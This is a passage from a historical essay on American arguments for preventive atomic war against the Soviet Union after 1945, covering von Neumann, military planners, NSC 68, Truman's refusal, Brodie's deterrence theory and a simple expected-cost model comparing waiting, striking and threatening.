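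Later writers repeated the quotation and sometimes made it look better documented than it was. American Heritage's notice of William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* says that Life quoted von Neumann in 1950, which would mean he was alive and could have objected. Blair dated the remark to 1950, and the reviewer probably mistook that for the year Life published it.

The date of von Neumann's proposal matters because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with in 1946, but it tested its first in August 1949 and had a few by 1950. According to Blair, von Neumann wanted the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons straight after the Second World War and use them before the Soviets had any. A Business Standard review of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of von Neumann says he wanted a surprise attack to destroy the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which fits 1950 but not 1946.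 If Blair's date is a few years too early, von Neumann was recommending an attack on a country that already had atomic bombs.

### Whether he had a proof

Because von Neumann helped to invent game theory, people often assume he calculated that the United States should attack. A passage republished by the history site Bunk claims that game theory "recommended" a surprise attack, but gives no calculation. Its author wonders whether von Neumann meant the remark, since he enjoyed provoking people.

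In 1928 von Neumann published his best-known early result in game theory, a theorem about two-person, zero-sum games such as chess, in which whatever one player wins the other loses (Leonard, 2009, *New Light on von Neumann*). It would not have settled whether to strike first, because atomic war is not zero-sum. Both countries can lose, and both can gain by avoiding war.

The remark does have a simple logic, the better-now-than-later argument. Blair also quotes von Neumann as saying, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when." This sets p, the probability of a later war, at 1. If war is certain, and will do more harm the longer the Soviets keep adding to their forces, then one o'clock is slightly better than five o'clock. This reasoning doesn't require game theory, and it doesn't show that p really was 1. The joke is only about when to attack, because it answers someone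 who has already agreed to bomb the Soviet Union.

Blair reports von Neumann's reasons for expecting a war. Von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, and that world government was inevitable and should come soon. But he did not believe anyone could establish it while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. He shared the goal of Russell and the federalists, but apparently saw no point in asking the Soviet Union to agree to it.

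### Other evidence of von Neumann's views

Other documents show that von Neumann expected war and hated communism, but they are much less clear about whether he wanted to attack. In a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, he wrote that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war, and that the United States therefore had to arm as fast as it could. Neither statement is a call to attack, and "very probably" is weaker than the certainty in Blair's quotation.

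Von Neumann described himself as "violently anti-Communist", a phrase that the book blog Journal of a Compulsive Reader (2010) connects to his family's experience of Béla Kun's communist revolution in Hungary in 1919. The 1930s affected him at least as much. Leonard quotes a 1949 letter to his wife Klari in which von Neumann said that the rise of Nazism and the world's response to it had left him with a "total disillusionment in human decency". Having watched other governments wait while Hitler grew stronger, he might well have thought it foolish to wait while Stalin did the same. His biographers disagree sharply about him. According to Leonard, Steve Heims criticises him as a Cold War hawk, while Norman Macrae celebrates his anti-communism. A reviewer in The New Republic warns against assuming that he was right about the Cold War because he was right about mathematics.

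In 1955 von Neumann wrote about the dangers of new weapons and other inventions in *Can We Survive Technology*, an essay for Fortune magazine. He still thought the world was too small for its technology, but he did not call for an attack. He thought there was no complete solution and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. The Business Standard's reviewer says he later retreated from preventive war, and this essay is at least consistent with that. He may also have thought it was too late, since both countries had hydrogen bombs by then.

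Von Neumann probably favoured preventive war in the late 1940s. Blair says so in his own voice and calls von Neumann one of the few scientists who did. But Blair is the main source for this claim, and nothing suggests that von Neumann's view changed what the government did.

### The bracketed paragraphs of the Crossroads report

A more official version of the argument came out of Operation Crossroads, the US atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had the results evaluated by a board led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gentile (2000) describes the board's final report of December 1947 in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*. The board thought that atomic bombs, used with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface", and that an enemy could use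 them without warning. It concluded that Americans had to revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and be ready to take offensive measures before a potential enemy could do serious damage.

When the Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House, they bracketed the paragraphs that dealt with this. Their covering letter explained that such a change of policy was a political decision for the president. They did not argue against it, and Gentile says they agreed that Truman should consider it. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, added a letter explaining that the bracketed passages concerned a law that would redefine aggression and "incipient attack". The law would require the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack.

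Gentile reads this as a proposal for preventive war that Forrestal softened by calling it retaliation. That may be right, depending on what "incipient" meant. If it meant only a raid about to begin, the law would have authorised pre-emption rather than preventive war. The board's wording allows either reading.

The Strategic Bombing Survey had already taken the broader view in an official 1947 report on the air campaigns of the Pacific war. It argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction", and that destroying that force before the enemy could use it was "defensive action and not aggression". This definition leaves no room for the idea of preventive war, because the enemy's buildup already counts as the first act of war. But the attacker has to guess what the force is for, and Soviet leaders could also have applied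 the definition to American bombers, whose targets included Soviet cities.

### Ofstie, Anderson and Matthews

General Orvil Anderson was the main author of that Survey report. In an interview that Gentile dates to 1943, he had said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." He became commandant of the Air War College in 1947 and often lectured there on the subject. He told officers that most of the bombers in an attack on the United States would reach their targets, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's ability to produce air power. He argued that doing so was defensive even if it looked like an attack.

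Other officers made similar arguments. A 1947 article in the Air Force's professional journal proposed sending bombers over the Soviet Union on one-way missions. The article changed the old saying about offence to "the best defense is the first offense in force". Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in the same journal a year later that the public needed to be "enlightened" so that the government would have the power to act against an enemy that was preparing to attack.

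Preventive war had at least one advocate in the Navy too. In a classified memorandum of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had worked on both the Bombing Survey and Crossroads, strongly recommended a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs, according to Gentile. Ofstie had no objection to "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow". He also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use biological weapons. The memorandum is good evidence of what he thought that spring, because he wrote it himself and did not expect the public to read it, but it is hard to know how settled his view was. In October 1949, when the Navy was fighting the Air Force over money for bombers, he told Congress that strategic bombing was militarily unsound and morally wrong.

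Anderson's lectures and Ofstie's memorandum caused no scandal, but a speech by Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, did. He spoke at the Boston Navy Yard in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Gentile quotes him as saying that the United States should declare its willingness to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War* (1950) quotes the phrase as "instituting ... a war of aggression for peace". Gentile's version appears to be what Matthews said. In the text that newspapers printed, Matthews went on to say that Americans would become "the first aggressors for peace", and Time seems to have combined the two passages.

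The difference matters because a war "to compel cooperation" seeks something the Soviet Union could in principle grant, and a country that declares its willingness to start one is making a threat. Time's version sounds like a call to attack. Matthews was vague about what he would demand, but his own wording is closer to Russell's position than to von Neumann's.

Anderson was less ambiguous, and recommended preventive war in an interview shortly after the speech. According to Time, he said he could destroy the five Russian "A-bomb nests" within a week if he got the order. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from the college within days. Gentile explains that Anderson had publicly contradicted the policy of containment and frightened the American people. Matthews kept his post until the following summer. Anderson had been teaching much the same doctrine for three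 years, so the Air Force seems to have objected at least as much to his telling a reporter as to the doctrine itself.

The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the affair had put his view before the country more forcefully than anything else could have. Brodie later described preventive war before 1950 as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. Some of its members held high rank, so the minority mattered more than its size suggests. But preventive war never became official policy, as Gentile acknowledges, and Truman and the officials who drafted NSC 68 explicitly rejected it in 1950.

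### What the war plans show

From 1946 the Joint Chiefs' staff also produced plans for atomic war with the Soviet Union. These were not arguments for preventive war, since staff officers write plans for wars they hope to avoid. Perkins treats two of them, Broiler and Trojan, as calls for a surprise attack, but a plan to bomb Soviet factories early in a war does not imply a wish to start one.

The plans that Gentile describes mostly look like plans for responding to a Soviet attack. Pincher, drafted in 1946, called for an immediate air offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, while the Navy protected the sea routes and the United States mobilised for an invasion. Planners began Broiler while budgets were shrinking, and the Joint Chiefs approved it in November 1947. By 1948 planners expected American and British troops in Europe to retreat while fighting and then try to stop the Soviet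 army at the Rhine, which is not how a country usually plans to begin a surprise attack. In the early studies, planners also predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, and that if one came, it would be because Soviet leaders had misjudged the risks.

Gentile argues, more subtly, that the planners wanted to win a war and gave little thought to deterring one. He thinks preventive war suited this aim, because a force designed to destroy Soviet industry does best if it strikes first. This shows why the idea appealed to officers, but most of them could accept that bombing first was an advantage without wanting to start the war. General Albert Wedemeyer, for example, warned the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union might soon be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. Gentile groups him with Anderson and Matthews, although his warning could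 equally support better intelligence or air defences.

Guidance the Joint Chiefs wrote in February 1947 on preparing industry for war comes closer to endorsing preventive war. It said the United States must "recognize early that a war is practically at hand", and that entering early would bring important military advantages and might be essential to stop the Soviet Union dominating the world. If war was at hand, this would have been pre-emption. But the Joint Chiefs wanted to enter early because American factories needed time to mobilise, and that gave them a motive to decide that war was at hand sooner than the evidence justified.

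### Groves, Churchill and Szilard

Lists of people who wanted to attack the Soviet Union often include General Groves, Winston Churchill and the physicist Leo Szilard, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Groves set out his view in a January 1946 memorandum on how atomic weapons would affect the army. If Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", he wrote, they would not let any country have atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that they trusted completely. If another country began to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. The text is not in doubt and plainly describes preventive war, but as a hypothetical about what a more ruthless country would do. Groves was also predicting that a Soviet bomb could take up to 20 years, so he can hardly have thought the decision was urgent.

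The most striking evidence about Churchill, who was out of office from 1945 to 1951, is secondhand. His doctor, Lord Moran, recorded him in 1946 as saying that the West should not wait until Russia was ready, but Moran reworked his diary before publishing it twenty years later. An FBI memorandum from 1947 reports that Churchill had suggested dropping an atomic bomb on the Kremlin, but it depends on a conversation with an American senator, so Churchill's words had passed through at least two people. Better evidence comes from a letter of April 1948, in which the American ambassador in London wrote that Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed. That October, Churchill said publicly that the West should settle its demands with the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb.

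The Office of Net Assessment names Churchill with Russell as an advocate of preventive war. According to the better sources, Churchill, like Russell, wanted to make a demand before going to war. He may have talked more wildly over dinner, as he did on many subjects. When he returned to power, he pressed for a summit with the Soviet leaders.

The claim about Szilard is the weakest. It reached later writers largely through Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy*, which cites people's recollections and a 1944 letter from Szilard to Vannevar Bush. Szilard wrote that there could be no peace if two powers had the bomb, unless they were bound in a political union, so all uranium deposits would have to be controlled "rigidly" and "if necessary by force". Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard for decades, says that Trachtenberg misunderstood the letter and that Szilard never supported a first strike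 on the Soviet Union.

Dannen is probably right. Szilard was prepared to see somebody use force, and since the Soviet Union was likely to have uranium, he may have realised whom it would be used against. But seizing or guarding mines is much less extreme than bombing Moscow, and he was writing to an American official while the United States and the Soviet Union were allies. After the war he wrote that more and more people were telling him privately that war with Russia was inevitable. He thought this a sign of grave danger, because war would become inevitable once Americans decided it was. It would be odd for someone who wanted that war to warn about this.

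### The studies of 1953 and 1954

Discussion of preventive war continued inside the government after Truman rejected it in 1950. The Soviet Union was building more bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and in August 1953 it tested a thermonuclear device. American officers who had worried about a few Soviet atomic bombs now had to plan for an attack that could destroy the country.

The historian David Rosenberg describes the studies that followed in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). An Air Force paper of August 1953, "The Coming National Crisis", predicted that the United States would soon be in a militarily unmanageable position. Before then, it would have to choose between relying on Soviet restraint and being ready for decisions that might lead to general war. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately bringing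 on a war with the Soviet Union in the near future, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. This was almost the same better-now-than-later argument as in 1946, except that the Soviet Union could now hit back. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, replied that such a war would violate the principles on which the country was founded.

President Eisenhower considered preventive war before he later ruled it out. In September 1953 he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, Americans would have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. He did not recommend an attack.

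By August 1954 Eisenhower was telling reporters that preventive war had become impossible, and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. That winter he approved a national security policy that required the United States and its allies to reject preventive war and any action meant to provoke war. Some people still doubted that the military had accepted this. Senator Wayne Morse accused Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, of leaning strongly towards preventive war, though Morse said this was his impression from listening to Radford. Eisenhower himself still planned to strike first if he had good evidence that a Soviet attack was about to begin.

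## Containment, and whether atomic war was coming anyway

Truman and Eisenhower never attacked the Soviet Union, and neither gave it an ultimatum to accept international control. The prevailing policy was containment, which meant patiently resisting Soviet expansion without starting a war. It was a bet that the atomic war that advocates of preventive war expected might never come.

### Kennan's case for patience

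In 1946 the diplomat George Kennan sent the State Department a long telegram from Moscow about what the Soviet government wanted. The next year he published a version of his views under the name "X", in an article that CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War* describes as the first public statement of containment. In that article, *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, Kennan (1947) portrayed Soviet leaders as hostile, secretive and almost impossible to persuade, but in no hurry. According to their theory, capitalism would eventually collapse, so they could wait, and the survival of the one socialist state mattered more than any adventure abroad. When they met a stronger force, they would retreat without much embarrassment and push somewhere else.

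Kennan's article bears directly on whether atomic war was coming, though it does not mention the atomic bomb. People who thought Stalin was another Hitler expected him to keep making demands until somebody had to fight him. Kennan thought Soviet leaders were readier than Hitler to give way at any one point, though a single defeat would not discourage them for long. He therefore wanted the United States to meet Soviet pressure with counter-pressure wherever it appeared, and to keep doing so for years.

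Kennan also thought time might favour the West. The Soviet population was exhausted and the economy was lopsided, with large steelworks but hardly any decent roads. Power had changed hands only once, from Lenin to Stalin, and Stalin had needed 12 years and millions of deaths to secure it. Kennan imagined the West holding out for ten to fifteen years, and thought the strain must eventually lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He was considering what the Soviet Union might lose over time, while those who wanted to attack had focused on what it would gain, above all the bomb. He admitted that nobody could prove the decay he suspected. The Soviet Union did break up, but 44 years later, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

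Kennan objected to threats because he believed Soviet leaders, like those of most governments, would protect their prestige by refusing to give in to a bully, even when they privately thought it sensible to give in. He wanted demands that they could meet without losing much face. An ultimatum to join a confederation or fight, printed in a magazine, did not allow that.

Kennan's account makes it plausible that threats would have won small concessions from the Soviet government, but rather implausible that they would have won its acceptance of the Baruch Plan. Someone defending Russell could reply that, by Kennan's own account, the government retreated before superior force, so it should have retreated before an atomic monopoly. But whether it would have done so probably depends on the demand. If it eased the pressure on a neighbouring country, a later government could resume it. The Baruch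 Plan would have put foreign inspectors inside Soviet factories and foreign managers in charge of the uranium. Kennan thought the dictatorship justified itself at home by claiming that enemies surrounded the country, and that claim would have been hard to maintain with the supposed enemies living there by treaty.

### The reasons in NSC 68

In January 1950 Paul Nitze succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's planning staff. He oversaw the completion of NSC 68 that spring. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, says the document called for tripling annual defence spending. Nitze and his colleagues were much more alarmed than Kennan. They believed the Kremlin planned to dominate the world, and that without a rapid build-up a disastrous situation might arise in 1954, once the Soviet Union had enough bombs. Air Force officers used much the same premises to argue for attacking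 the Soviet Union.

The National Security Council's *NSC 68* set out four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a faster build-up. It presented the case for war fairly. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only because that suited it for now. Some added that democracies would never mobilise properly unless they were fighting. Nitze and his colleagues thought history gave this last argument considerable support.

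They still rejected war because they did not expect atomic bombing alone to make the Kremlin surrender. They also thought a surprise attack would be "repugnant" to many Americans, and that although the public would probably rally, the shock of having started the war would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, or that their government had honestly tried to settle matters peacefully. These doubts would be more common in Western Europe, which the Soviet army would have occupied in the meantime, killing outspoken opponents of communism. The United States would then have to build a new international order among people who blamed it for the war, and would be hardly any closer to winning the argument with communism.

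This last objection is practical as well as moral. If it is right, much of the danger would remain even after a victorious war, because somebody would still have to stop a ruined and resentful world from building atomic bombs.

It is hard to tell how much the moral reasons mattered. In a passage reprinted by Lumen Learning, the paper allows a free society to use force when another society "seeks to impose its will upon it". Nitze and his colleagues thought the Soviet Union was trying to do that, so this principle alone would not have ruled out an attack. But they were writing for the president, in a report that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) describes as once classified, so they had less reason than a politician giving a speech to include moral arguments for show.

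They made one exception, for pre-emption. The United States could strike if a Soviet blow was demonstrably on its way or about to fall, and it should be alert enough to do so "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered". But once both sides have bombs and follow such a rule, each has to worry in a crisis that the other will mistake its precautions for an attack.

The National Security Council rejected Russell's option in half a sentence, saying without argument that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. More surprisingly, it doubted that the United States should accept international control even if the Soviet Union agreed to it. It reasoned that an agreement on atomic weapons alone would disarm the Americans more than the Russians, who could then invade Western Europe with ordinary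 armies. If the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted control of both atomic and conventional weapons, but changed nothing else, the American government "would have to consider very carefully" whether to agree. By 1950, the United States had lost the monopoly behind a threat like Russell's, and its government was no longer sure that it wanted what the threat was supposed to obtain.

The chapter on isolation predicts that if the United States withdrew to its own hemisphere while the Soviet Union took over Eurasia, many Americans might come to favour a surprise attack out of desperation. One purpose of the build-up was therefore to prevent that desperation.

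### Truman's refusal

In a broadcast on 1 September 1950, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". The speech was mainly about Korea, and in the Truman Library's text this is the seventh of eight statements of American aims. The third was that the United States did not want the fighting to grow into a general war. Thirty governments had promised help in Korea, and Truman probably wanted to reassure them as well as to correct his Secretary of the Navy.

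He kept to this position until he left office. Truman (1953) said in *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* that atomic war was "not a possible policy for rational men". In his farewell address later that month, reproduced in Truman Library Institute's *Historic Speeches* (2017), he described letters from impatient people asking why he didn't issue an ultimatum, make all-out war and drop the atomic bomb. He answered, "We are not made that way," explaining that Americans could not freely violate the principles they were trying to defend. Truman had ordered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so he evidently saw a great difference between using the bomb to end a war and using it to begin one.

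Gentile quotes Truman's memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Truman was assuming that there would otherwise be peace, which supporters of preventive war denied. Gentile also warns that Truman was interpreting the past through a theory of deterrence that developed after 1950. When Truman refused to start an atomic war, nobody in government yet had a settled account of what would stop the other side from starting one later.

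### Brodie and deterrence

Bernard Brodie did more than anyone to provide that account. He was a 35-year-old specialist in naval strategy at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and within days he had switched to studying the new weapon. In a 1946 essay he wrote that the chief purpose of the military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* calls him the first person to express the idea of nuclear deterrence cogently.

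The essay does not make clear what Brodie thought about preventive war, because a strategist can believe that armies should avert wars and still wonder whether one early war would avert a much worse one. His letter to Anderson shows he was interested in the idea in 1950, but the sentence Gentile quotes does not show whether Brodie agreed with it.

By 1959, in *Strategy in the Missile Age*, Brodie had decided against preventive war. His reason, quoted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2018), was that such a war might destroy the things, such as personal freedom, that it would be fought to protect. He didn't think this had to be certain, writing that "it is enough that there is a large chance that it would". He also thought that American culture strongly resisted hitting first. Having rejected preventive war, the United States was committed "completely and inevitably" to deterrence.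 It would have to keep forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate for as long as it had an enemy with the bomb.

Supporters of preventive war argued that war was better now than later, because even a modest chance of a later catastrophe justified it. Brodie reasoned in a similar way but reached the opposite conclusion, that a large chance of an immediate catastrophe ruled the war out. Since both were being cautious, but about different risks, choosing between their positions requires comparing those risks.

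### Waiting, striking and threatening compared

The simple version of the better-now-than-later argument assumes that winning the first war abolishes the second, and it has no place for threats. A slightly longer version corrects both faults. Let

- N be the cost of a war now,
- L the cost of a later war,
- p the chance of that later war if the United States waits,
- q the chance that the Soviet Union obeys a threat,
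- r the share of the later risk that remains even after an American victory.

The expected costs are then:

- waiting: pL
- striking: N + rpL
- threatening: (1 − q)(N + rpL)

The last line assumes that if the Soviet Union refuses, the United States always carries out its threat, and that if the Soviet Union accepts, the danger ends.

Suppose, for illustration, that N = 10, L = 200 and r = 0.5. The later war is then twenty times as bad as the early one, and winning the early war halves the risk of the later one. Nobody in the 1940s could have measured the real values. With these numbers, striking beats waiting if 10 + 100p < 200p, or p > 0.1.

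Now suppose p is only 0.02. The expected loss is 4 from waiting and 12 from striking, so attacking would be a bad mistake. A threat with an 80 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of 2.4, which is better than waiting. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 8.4, more than twice that of waiting. Russell could therefore have been right to recommend a threat even if von Neumann was wrong to want an attack, but only if Soviet consent was likely. Russell thought consent "highly probable" in 1947 but expected a refusal in May 1948, and somewhere between those estimates a threat becomes worse than waiting.

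| Chance of a later war (p) | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Chance of obedience at which a threat beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 11 | above 82% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 12 | above 67% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 15 | above 33% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 20 | above 0% |
| 0.30 | 60 | 40 | any |

In the bottom row, war is better than waiting, so making the threat is also better than waiting, even if the Soviet Union is certain to refuse. Russell took roughly this position in his letter to Marseille.

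The results depend just as heavily on the numbers that people argued about less. If victory removed all the later risk, an attack would be justified if p exceeded only 0.05. If nine-tenths of the risk remained, p would have to exceed 0.5, and if 95 per cent remained, an attack would not be justified even if the later war were certain. This is why NSC 68's worry about the world after an American victory matters so much. A more destructive early war also raises the threshold. With r back at 0.5, increasing N from 10 to 50 raises the necessary p from 0.1 to 0.5.

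The threat looks better here than it should, because a government forced to sign a treaty may cheat. If half the later risk remains after the Soviets accept, then in Russell's best case (p = 0.02 and q = 0.8) the loss from the threat rises by 1.6 to 4, the same as the loss from waiting.

Like the simple version, the model leaves out any moral objection to starting a war, and it adds up harm without considering who suffers it. It also omits the fact that a government can reconsider waiting the next year but can't undo a war. Supporters of attacking would answer that the chance to win with few losses was disappearing. The model also doesn't count the harms of waiting other than a great war, such as four decades of Soviet rule in Eastern Europe.

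Most importantly, the model treats p as fixed, although it depended partly on what the two governments did. If p is 0.15, striking has an expected loss of 25 and waiting 30, so striking is better. If a strong deterrent halves p to 0.075, the expected losses fall to 17.5 for striking and 15 for waiting, so waiting is better. Brodie and Nitze hoped to lower p, while von Neumann, if Blair quoted him correctly, treated it as 1.

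### What happened instead

Gavin writes in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* that most responsible people seventy years earlier had expected a third world war far worse than the first two. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without having fought the United States directly on anything like that scale. Von Neumann's claim that war with the Soviet Union was "not a question of whether but when" was therefore wrong.

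The risk of atomic war may still have been large. Between 1958 and 1961 the two sides repeatedly confronted each other over West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist territory and which the West could not have defended with conventional forces. In October 1962 they did so again over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In November 1983 NATO held the exercise Able Archer while Soviet leaders feared a Western nuclear first strike. Gavin finds the documents from all three periods frightening to read. He also points to work by Eric Schlosser and Scott Sagan on accidents and mistakes in the armed forces' handling of nuclear weapons.

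Historians disagree about which of these count. *America's Cold Warrior* counts only Berlin in 1961 and Cuba as genuine nuclear crises of the Cold War, which leaves out 1983, but it says the United States and the Soviet Union very nearly went to nuclear war over Cuba. Nitze was in the room with President Kennedy during both crises.

Gavin adds that nuclear weapons caused the worst of these crises. The Cuban missile crisis could not have happened without them, and the Berlin crises may have begun with Soviet anger at an American move to arm West German forces with nuclear weapons. Listing each crisis simply as a war that nuclear weapons prevented would therefore be misleading, since some of the crises would not have arisen without those weapons.

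### Why one history cannot fix the odds

Four decades of peace are fairly weak evidence that p was low. Suppose someone in 1949 thought p was equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.5. The chance of avoiding war was 98 per cent if p was 0.02 and 50 per cent if it was 0.5. Having seen no war, this person should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, which still leaves the question open.

Telling a risk of 0.02 from one of 0.1 is much harder, and in the example above 0.1 is where attacking starts to beat waiting. The chances of avoiding war are 98 and 90 per cent, so the fact that peace held is only weak evidence for the lower risk. Over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the Soviet collapse, a total risk of 2 per cent is about one chance in 2,000 each year, and 10 per cent is about one in 400. No historian can tell from the events of 1955 or 1974 which of these the yearly risk was.

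People can read the near misses either way. If Cuba had one chance in ten of ending in nuclear war, that crisis alone brought p up to 0.1. But the crisis can also be evidence that leaders who came close enough to see what war would mean found a way to retreat. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how easily the crisis could have gone differently, which is the original question. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War, after reading millions of pages about it. It is harder still to explain why a war didn't happen. Survivorship also biases the judgment, because a nuclear war would have left fewer people to conclude that containment had been a mistake.

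A second case adds a little evidence. When China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, some American officials wanted a preventive attack, while others wanted to negotiate. President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to study the spread of nuclear weapons in general. According to Gavin, the committee considered options from rolling back existing nuclear states by force to helping friendly countries get the bomb, and recommended every measure short of preventive action. Johnson made stopping the spread a much higher priority, which prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. No nuclear war with China followed. Two lucky or well-managed cases are too few to calculate a rate, and the second was hardly independent of the first, because by 1964 Americans had 15 years' practice at living with a nuclear-armed enemy.

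### Deterrence or luck

Gavin names John Lewis Gaddis, Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and John Mearsheimer among the many scholars who think that nuclear weapons made relations between the superpowers stable. They reason that hardly any political aim is worth a nuclear war, so governments back down well before one starts. This would explain why two bitter rivals never fought even a conventional war with each other. If they are right, the Soviet bomb, which a preventive war was supposed to stop, helped to keep the peace.

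Others think that p was substantial throughout and that containment avoided war by luck. Their best evidence is the accidents. Fear of retaliation can stop a leader from ordering an attack, but it can't prevent a technical fault or a misunderstood exercise. It may even make these more dangerous, because a government afraid of losing its forces before it can use them has a reason to fire before it is sure it is under attack.

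Gavin thinks nobody knows which is right. He adds that without nuclear weapons the two blocs might still have balanced each other, grudgingly accepted each other's territory and avoided the major crises. If so, deterrence did little to keep the peace, and a world without nuclear weapons would have needed less luck to keep it.

Deterrence and luck are compatible explanations because they mostly explain different things. Deterrence explains well why no leader deliberately started a nuclear war, and luck may be part of why nobody stumbled into one. Von Neumann, Anderson and Russell were mainly worried about deliberate war. They expected the Soviet Union, once it was strong enough, to attack or to push until somebody had to fight. It was strong enough for decades and did neither, as Kennan had predicted, though he was writing about its ideology and not about the bomb. That is reasonable evidence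 that the three overestimated the part of p that comes from deliberate war.

War by accident or misjudgement may have been a much greater danger than they allowed for. This danger raises p, which by itself would strengthen the case for preventive war, but it also raises r, because accidents can happen between any two nuclear-armed rivals. By Gavin's count, eight more countries have built the bomb since 1945. Defeating the Soviet Union would have removed one of them, and the United States would have had to keep watch over all the others, using force if necessary, for as long as anyone knew how to make a bomb.

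## Whether the American monopoly could have compelled or defeated the Soviet Union

Russell thought Stalin would give in to an ultimatum because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The officers who wanted to strike first expected to win for the same reason. Both arguments depended on the monopoly being enough to defeat the Soviet Union, or at least on Stalin believing it was. American records that were secret at the time make this doubtful for most of the four years the monopoly lasted.

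### Bombs, bombers and maps

The official count of American bombs comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, perhaps because the two sources differ on what counts as a finished bomb. Figures for aircraft are harder to find. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), an essay based largely on other histories, gives one for 1947, and *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) gives one for June 1950.

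| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, according to Gartner | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 22 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | – |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | more than 260 |

In 1947, when Russell called Soviet consent "highly probable", the United States had 13 bombs and 22 bombers that could carry them. It did not have a large stockpile until about 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

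The bombs were also far from ready to use. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept them, and the Strategic Air Command, which would have had to drop them, had no access to them. In April 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. According to Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill*, a crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. The commission kept the size of the stockpile so secret that the officers who drafted the war plan Broiler assumed they would have at least 100 bombs. In June 1948, Battle writes, there were barely 50.

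The B-29 also lacked the range to reach some targets and return, so Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions. Bases in Britain or Egypt would have helped, but as late as June 1950 the United States had no atomic-equipped bombers stationed abroad. Strategic Air Command planners thought bombing Moscow into submission would take three months because they had too few forward bases and too little fuel overseas.

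Crews might not have found their targets either. By 1947 the Air Force had listed more than 5,000 targets, including 4,000 industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but much of the information in the crews' target folders was old or wrong. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so its officers interviewed former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought there. In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, doubted that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences and hit targets whose locations nobody knew accurately. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but the Air Force had admitted similar problems with its maps.

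The Office of Net Assessment's study has a good reply, which is that the Truman administration chose to keep its stockpile small. It could have spent more on bombs if it had wanted to use them. Truman instead held the defence budget to about $14 billion, partly because he feared rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union. A president who had decided in 1945 to exploit the monopoly would have had a stronger force by 1948. But he would have had to persuade the country to prepare for another war while it was bringing its soldiers home, and Stalin would probably have noticed the preparations.

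### The Harmon study

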